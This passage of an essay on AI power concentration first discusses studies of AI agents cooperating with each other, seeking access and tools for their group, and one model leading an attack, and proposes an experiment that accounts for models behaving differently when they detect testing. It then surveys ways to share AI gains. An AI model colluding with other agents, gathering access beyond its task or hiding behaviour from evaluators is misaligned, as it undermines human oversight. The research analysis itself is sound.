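The most worrying explanation is that the systems cooperate to pursue their own goals. Potter and colleagues show that models can act on a goal nobody assigned, but a goal that appears in one situation may not appear in the next. To show that a model has lasting goals, a study would have to find it pursuing the same goal across unrelated tasks, even when its instructions and training pushed the other way. None of these studies found that. The Hugging Face agents came closest when they began seeking access and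 tools for the group, but they were mostly trying to pass a test.

One experiment could do much to separate these explanations. Researchers would train two versions of a model that differed only in whether they had practised working with other agents. They would then pair each version with a copy of itself, another company's model or a human on the same tasks. They would also vary whether the model was told not to help its partner and whether helping would make it fail its own task, which gives 24 combinations in all.

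| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training to collaborate | The version without that training cooperates much less |
| Instructions | An explicit prohibition ends most of the cooperation |
| Imitation of people | Both versions help humans and AIs about equally |
| Goals of their own | Cooperation survives prohibition and personal cost, and depends on whether the partner serves the same goal |

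More than one of these could be true. Models might also realise they were in an experiment and behave differently, so researchers would need to hide the purpose of the tasks and look for the same pattern in ordinary use.

The August investigations couldn't settle the matter. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's account relies largely on old training records, which can show that a habit grew but not exactly why. METR has called for independent researchers to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, work that could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To study the model that led the attack, they would also need OpenAI to restore it, because the company has deactivated and encrypted it and says that even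 its own researchers can't use it.

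## Which arrangements would give everyone a claim on the gains?

Whoever ends up controlling superintelligence, everyone else would be safer with a claim on the gains that didn't depend on the winners' generosity. Researchers, companies and politicians have proposed several arrangements that would create such a claim. They differ in who pays, who receives, who can revoke them, and whether they would still bind the payer once it no longer needed the recipients.

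The main choices are payments, ownership and control. Once Ben can carry crates alone with his trolley, he could promise Ana 20 dollars a job, make her half-owner of the trolley, or fit a lock that opens only with both their keys. He could stop the payments at any time. Half-ownership would entitle her to half the profits, but she would need a court to uphold it, and Ben could shrink her stake by selling cheap shares to his friends. The lock would give her control, because he couldn't use the trolley without her until somebody cut the lock off.

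### A promise to give away a windfall

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. What a company owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, the rate rises with each slice:

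| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Part of that slice owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company's profits equal 5% of world output. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%. It owes 1% of the next 0.9%, which comes to 0.009% of world output, and 20% of the remaining 4%, which comes to 0.8%. The total is 0.809% of world output, or about 16% of the company's profits. If the world produced 100 trillion dollars a year, the company would earn 5 trillion and give away 809 billion, about 100 dollars a year for each person alive. That would help a poor family a good deal, but it would not be enough to live on in a rich country.

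One objection is that such a promise weakens the incentive to build better AI. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a signatory always keeps at least half of any extra profit. Competition is a harder problem, because a rival that had the same profits but hadn't signed would have 19% more to reinvest. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the terms to leave signatories competitive.

The promise is cheapest when victory is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning 5 trillion dollars a year from 2060. They put the expected cost of signing at about 650 million dollars, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They are comparing an entire future commitment with one year's donations, so the burden is lighter than it sounds.)

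The legal argument also depends on signing early. American courts generally let directors make gifts that might benefit the company, and judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay when the company was small but eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion.

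If a company values money 10% less for each year it has to wait, a 1% chance of owing 1 dollar in 40 years costs about 0.02 cents today. A 50% chance of owing it in three years costs about 38 cents, or 1,700 times as much. Directors who think they are about to win would therefore find the clause much harder to justify to shareholders. No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause.

Critics would rather have elected governments tax the windfall and decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better, and their clause could excuse companies if the combined burden of taxes and the clause became unreasonable. But a clause needs only the consent of individual companies, not the political majority that a large tax reform requires. A clause can also send money abroad, which most taxes don't do. They haven't settled who would distribute the money. They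 also concede that careful drafting could close loopholes but couldn't by itself stop a company determined to break its word.

### Shares that anyone can buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) describes a model in which outsiders can own part of the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The companies would operate under government rules, and individuals, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. Even a rival state could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo". People can already buy shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, for example, although a few insiders hold the controlling stakes. He says he doesn't hold the idea with great conviction.

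Under this arrangement, investors buy shares and receive part of the profits, but nobody donates anything, so people without savings get nothing directly. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. If the US government took over AI development, 95.8% of the world's people would own no part of it. He estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92. If a fraction p of the population own equal shares and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p, so ownership split equally among all Americans would be more unequal, at about 0.96.

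Open investment would spread ownership over more countries than a project owned equally by all Americans, but it would leave more of it with the very rich. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so they would own about half of the AI companies if everyone invested in proportion to their wealth. In the American project, no 1% of humanity could own more than about 24%. Bostrom adds that governments would tax the profits and dividends, and that charities and public funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

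Bostrom's model also entrenches people who are already rich, partly on purpose. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose any attempt to seize the companies, and small shareholders benefit from their resistance. He also wants governments to reassure investors by promising not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. Such a promise would protect a Kenyan teacher's pension, but it would also protect billionaires from voters who later decided that the gains had gone to too few people.

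Owning most of a company's shares doesn't necessarily bring control of it. Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry 1,000 votes and others only one. If the public held 99% of the shares with one vote each, and the founders held 1% with 1,000 votes each, the founders would cast 91% of the votes. The public would be entitled to nearly all the dividends, but the founders could decide not to pay any.

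Bostrom suggests several ways to make seizure difficult, including treaties and placing data centres in many countries. In the most ambitious, foreign governments hold cryptographic keys. Suppose nine countries have keys and the data centres keep running only if at least four of them regularly send a signed message. Any six countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, which would give foreign owners some control as well as a right to profits. The threat would work against a government that needed those data centres, but a government with superintelligence might find a way around the locks or build new data centres without them. Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and hopes that better arrangements can follow.

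### Public funds and accounts

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of people who may have no savings. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed one for the United States that would give every citizen a stake (quoted in Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory", and Tech Policy Press complains that the mechanisms are vague.

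OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already raised the idea with Trump in 2025. The company has reportedly offered to donate 1 to 5% of its shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Trump confirmed in June that he was considering ways to make the public a "partner" in AI companies, but Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* reported that nobody had agreed on terms. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for the plan.

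Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the big AI companies, payable in shares. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) estimates that the resulting fund would hold 7 trillion dollars, or about 20,000 dollars per American. OpenAI's donation of a 5% stake would be worth about 125 dollars per American at the company's June valuation. If both funds paid out 4% of their value a year, each person would receive about 820 dollars annually from Sanders's fund and 5 dollars from OpenAI's.

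A government that owns part of an AI company also has to regulate it, and might hesitate to block a dangerous model that pays for voters' dividends. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that Sanders's plan could speed up a merging of state and corporate interests, according to ARY News' *Trump administration explores taking an equity stake in OpenAI* (2026). *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests the companies may welcome government ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. The government could limit the conflict by giving up its votes. When the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted a passive stake without board seats.

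On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a "public benefit fund" of its own, which would receive 5% of the company's shares. Its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it has yet to announce, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The money could go to charities or directly to "specific populations". TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating* estimated that the fund would start with almost 50 billion dollars if Anthropic were worth a trillion. That would be enough for a single payment of about 6 dollars to each person in the world.

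The fund's share could grow considerably, depending on how Anthropic counts increases in its value. If that value rose tenfold, the share would reach 15% if each step is 50% above the previous one (five full steps), or 41% if each step is half of the original baseline (18 steps). But the board doesn't have to make any of these additions, and the plan needs shareholders' approval. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026) points out that the terms could change and that a fall in the share price would shrink the fund. Anthropic would also own the fund, so the people it was meant to help would have no shares to sell or vote.

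Capital accounts would put assets in people's own names. The United States already has investment accounts for children, called Trump Accounts, and the Treasury said in September that it was trying to enrol up to 60 million children automatically. Anthropic (2026) wants to extend such accounts to young adults and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move for a new job. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the existing accounts can hold only index funds, and the company wants to let them hold shares in AI developers too.

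The accounts would need time to grow. One that starts with 1,000 dollars and earns 7% a year would hold about 3,400 dollars after 18 years but only 1,145 after two. Anthropic admits that the accounts couldn't make up for a permanent loss of work that came soon. It thinks the country might need a universal basic income or a public wealth fund if unemployment passed its historical peaks, but it isn't ready to recommend either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests paying for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Anthropic had committed far less money before the October announcement. Fortune (2026) reported in June that it had committed 200 million dollars to research on such policies.

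Politicians could cut or revoke most of these public benefits, as Alaska's governor did when he halved the oil dividend. Personal accounts may be somewhat safer than a central fund, because taking money out of millions of them would probably provoke more anger than paying a smaller dividend. The accounts would still depend on a government that respects property.

### People in other countries

Most of the proposals from 2026 are for Americans. The Decoder reports that OpenAI says the solutions "must ultimately be global", but OpenAI's proposal mainly concerns the United States. Anthropic says it began with the United States because it is based in San Francisco and Americans use Claude the most. A Malaysian who loses her job to an American AI system would get nothing from a fund for US citizens.

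Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has asked two ministries to study a Malaysian fund, an idea he took from Sanders, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026). His government hasn't decided how to finance the fund or who would qualify. It already demands something from foreign investors in return for access. Google, which is investing 15 billion dollars in the country, has committed to spending 600 million ringgit on water supplies and is expected to train 1,000 Malaysians in advanced AI. Malaysia has bargaining power because Google wants to build there, and it will have less if that changes.

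Countries that can't attract a data centre might do better through an international agency. Belfield proposes one that would share AI's benefits as well as monitor safety, and would let its members import advanced chips. The chips would give members something to build on even if the payments stopped. But the few countries that control the supply of chips could cut members off, and chips that were valuable in 2026 might be nearly useless against a superintelligence.

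A joint project would give countries other than the leading one a share of control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* recommends giving one project a monopoly on developing AGI and modelling it on Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. Such a project should also make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to how much they invested and how much they used the network, but a second body gave every country one vote. Bostrom describes the United States as dominating Intelsat at first, then gradually losing influence to the other members. Under similar rules, a poor country could have more say in an AGI project than it could get by buying shares on a stock exchange.

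Bostrom doubts that governments could set up an international AI project in time, or keep its secrets if its staff came from all over the world. Intelsat did not prevent rivals, since the Soviet Union and its allies built their own satellite system. An international project could have a monopoly on AGI only if the United States and China closed their national projects, which neither has offered to do.

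### Bargaining over data

AI companies need writing, research and other information that people produce. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that these people should act together to demand a share of the gains. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of its value goes to whoever can collect and process it on a large scale. Journalists, scientists and artists would therefore form organisations to negotiate with AI companies over payment and how the companies may use their work.

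Suppose ten newspapers own archives that are worth 100 to an AI company if it has all of them and 99 if it has any nine. The company won't pay more than 1 for the last archive, so if each newspaper negotiates as though it were the last, they get at most 10 between them. If they refuse to sell separately, they can withhold the full 100, and an even split with the company would give them 5 each. But the company could offer one newspaper 6 to sell separately, just as Lena could tempt Rita away from Raj in the glove market.

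Competition law is another obstacle, since newspapers that agree on a price may look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear which joint ventures are legal and to create exemptions for them if necessary. They answer the objection that this would slow AI down by arguing that people supply better information when they share in the gains, so AI would improve. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have too much political influence and national rules are hard to coordinate. Free models aren't enough either if the best models stay ahead of them or if only rich companies can profit from the free ones.

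This bargaining power may not last. A company that already has a copy of an archive doesn't need to buy it again, and future systems might learn mostly from their own experiments. *Democratising AI* (2023) leaves open whether and how people should be paid when a model keeps producing value after training. Someone whose knowledge no company wants would get nothing in any case, like the player in Shapley's model who adds nothing to any coalition.

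### AI that serves a broad public

All these claims could fail if the owners of superintelligence decided to ignore them and their AI obeyed. To guard against this, developers could train the systems to serve a broad public. Such a system might do ordinary work for its owner but refuse to help the owner stop paying dividends, cancel an election or cut off a town's water. This goes further than law-following AI, which could help prevent coups, because the system would also refuse some orders that might be legal.

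Amodei makes a narrower proposal, that fully autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior commanders. That would protect the institutions through which people can claim a share. A system that served the public directly would also need instructions about whose interests count and what to do when they conflict. If its developers left out foreigners, for example, it might defend Americans' dividends while helping to take foreigners' land.

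Whoever could retrain the system could revoke the arrangement. Developers could require several parties to approve any retraining, perhaps using keys like those in Bostrom's plan for data centres. But they might need to correct a dangerous mistake quickly, and each additional keyholder would slow them down. If nobody could change the system, a mistake about what the public wanted could become permanent. No leading developer is known to have given the public, or anyone acting for it, a veto over retraining.

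### What would still bind the winners

The table assumes that the payer has become strong enough to do without the recipients' work, money and goodwill.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who receives | Who can revoke it | Would it still bind? | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | People in general, through a distributor | A company that defies the courts | Only if courts can enforce it | No known case |
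| Open Global Investment | Companies, out of profits | Anyone who can buy shares | The host government or controlling shareholders | Perhaps, while powerful people also own shares | In part |
| National wealth fund | Companies or taxpayers | Citizens | The government | Only if voters control the government | Not yet for AI |
| Anthropic's fund | Its shareholders | Charities and groups it selects | Its board and shareholders | Probably not | Announced |
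| Capital accounts | Governments and donors | Account holders | The government | Only if it respects property | For US children |
| International agency | Countries that control chips | Members that follow the rules | The same countries | Not if members need their chips and they need nothing back | No |
| Data bargaining | AI developers | Organised producers | Either side, when a contract ends | Not if AI needs no new human data | Not on this scale |
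| AI that serves the public | Owners, who give up some control | Whomever it is trained to serve | Whoever can retrain it | Yes, if the training works and nobody can undo it alone | No known case |

Most of these arrangements need a court that the winners can't control. A company that could influence judges or ignore their rulings could break a Windfall Clause and dilute its shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this problem largely to others. Bostrom would give many powerful people and countries a reason to defend the same property rights, and the foreign data centres and keys in his proposal would give them some means to do it. That would work better against a president with ordinary powers than against one with an army of obedient machines.

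Outsiders should also prefer assets they can hold now to payments that begin after somebody has won, because a promise to share protects the party that makes it only until then. When Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public, and promised to give every child in the United States one share of SpaceX next year. At that week's price, the gift would have been worth about $146 per child and $10.7 billion in all. TechRadar doubts he will deliver, but if he does, the shares will be harder to take back than a promise.

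Giving everyone shares would only weakly protect their claim on the gains unless they also had some control. Small owners would need enough votes that the founders couldn't outvote them, and a government that counted those votes honestly. They might also need a say in any retraining of the systems that guard their property. If AI systems gained the right to own property, they could buy shares too, and people might eventually be outvoted in the companies that were supposed to support them.
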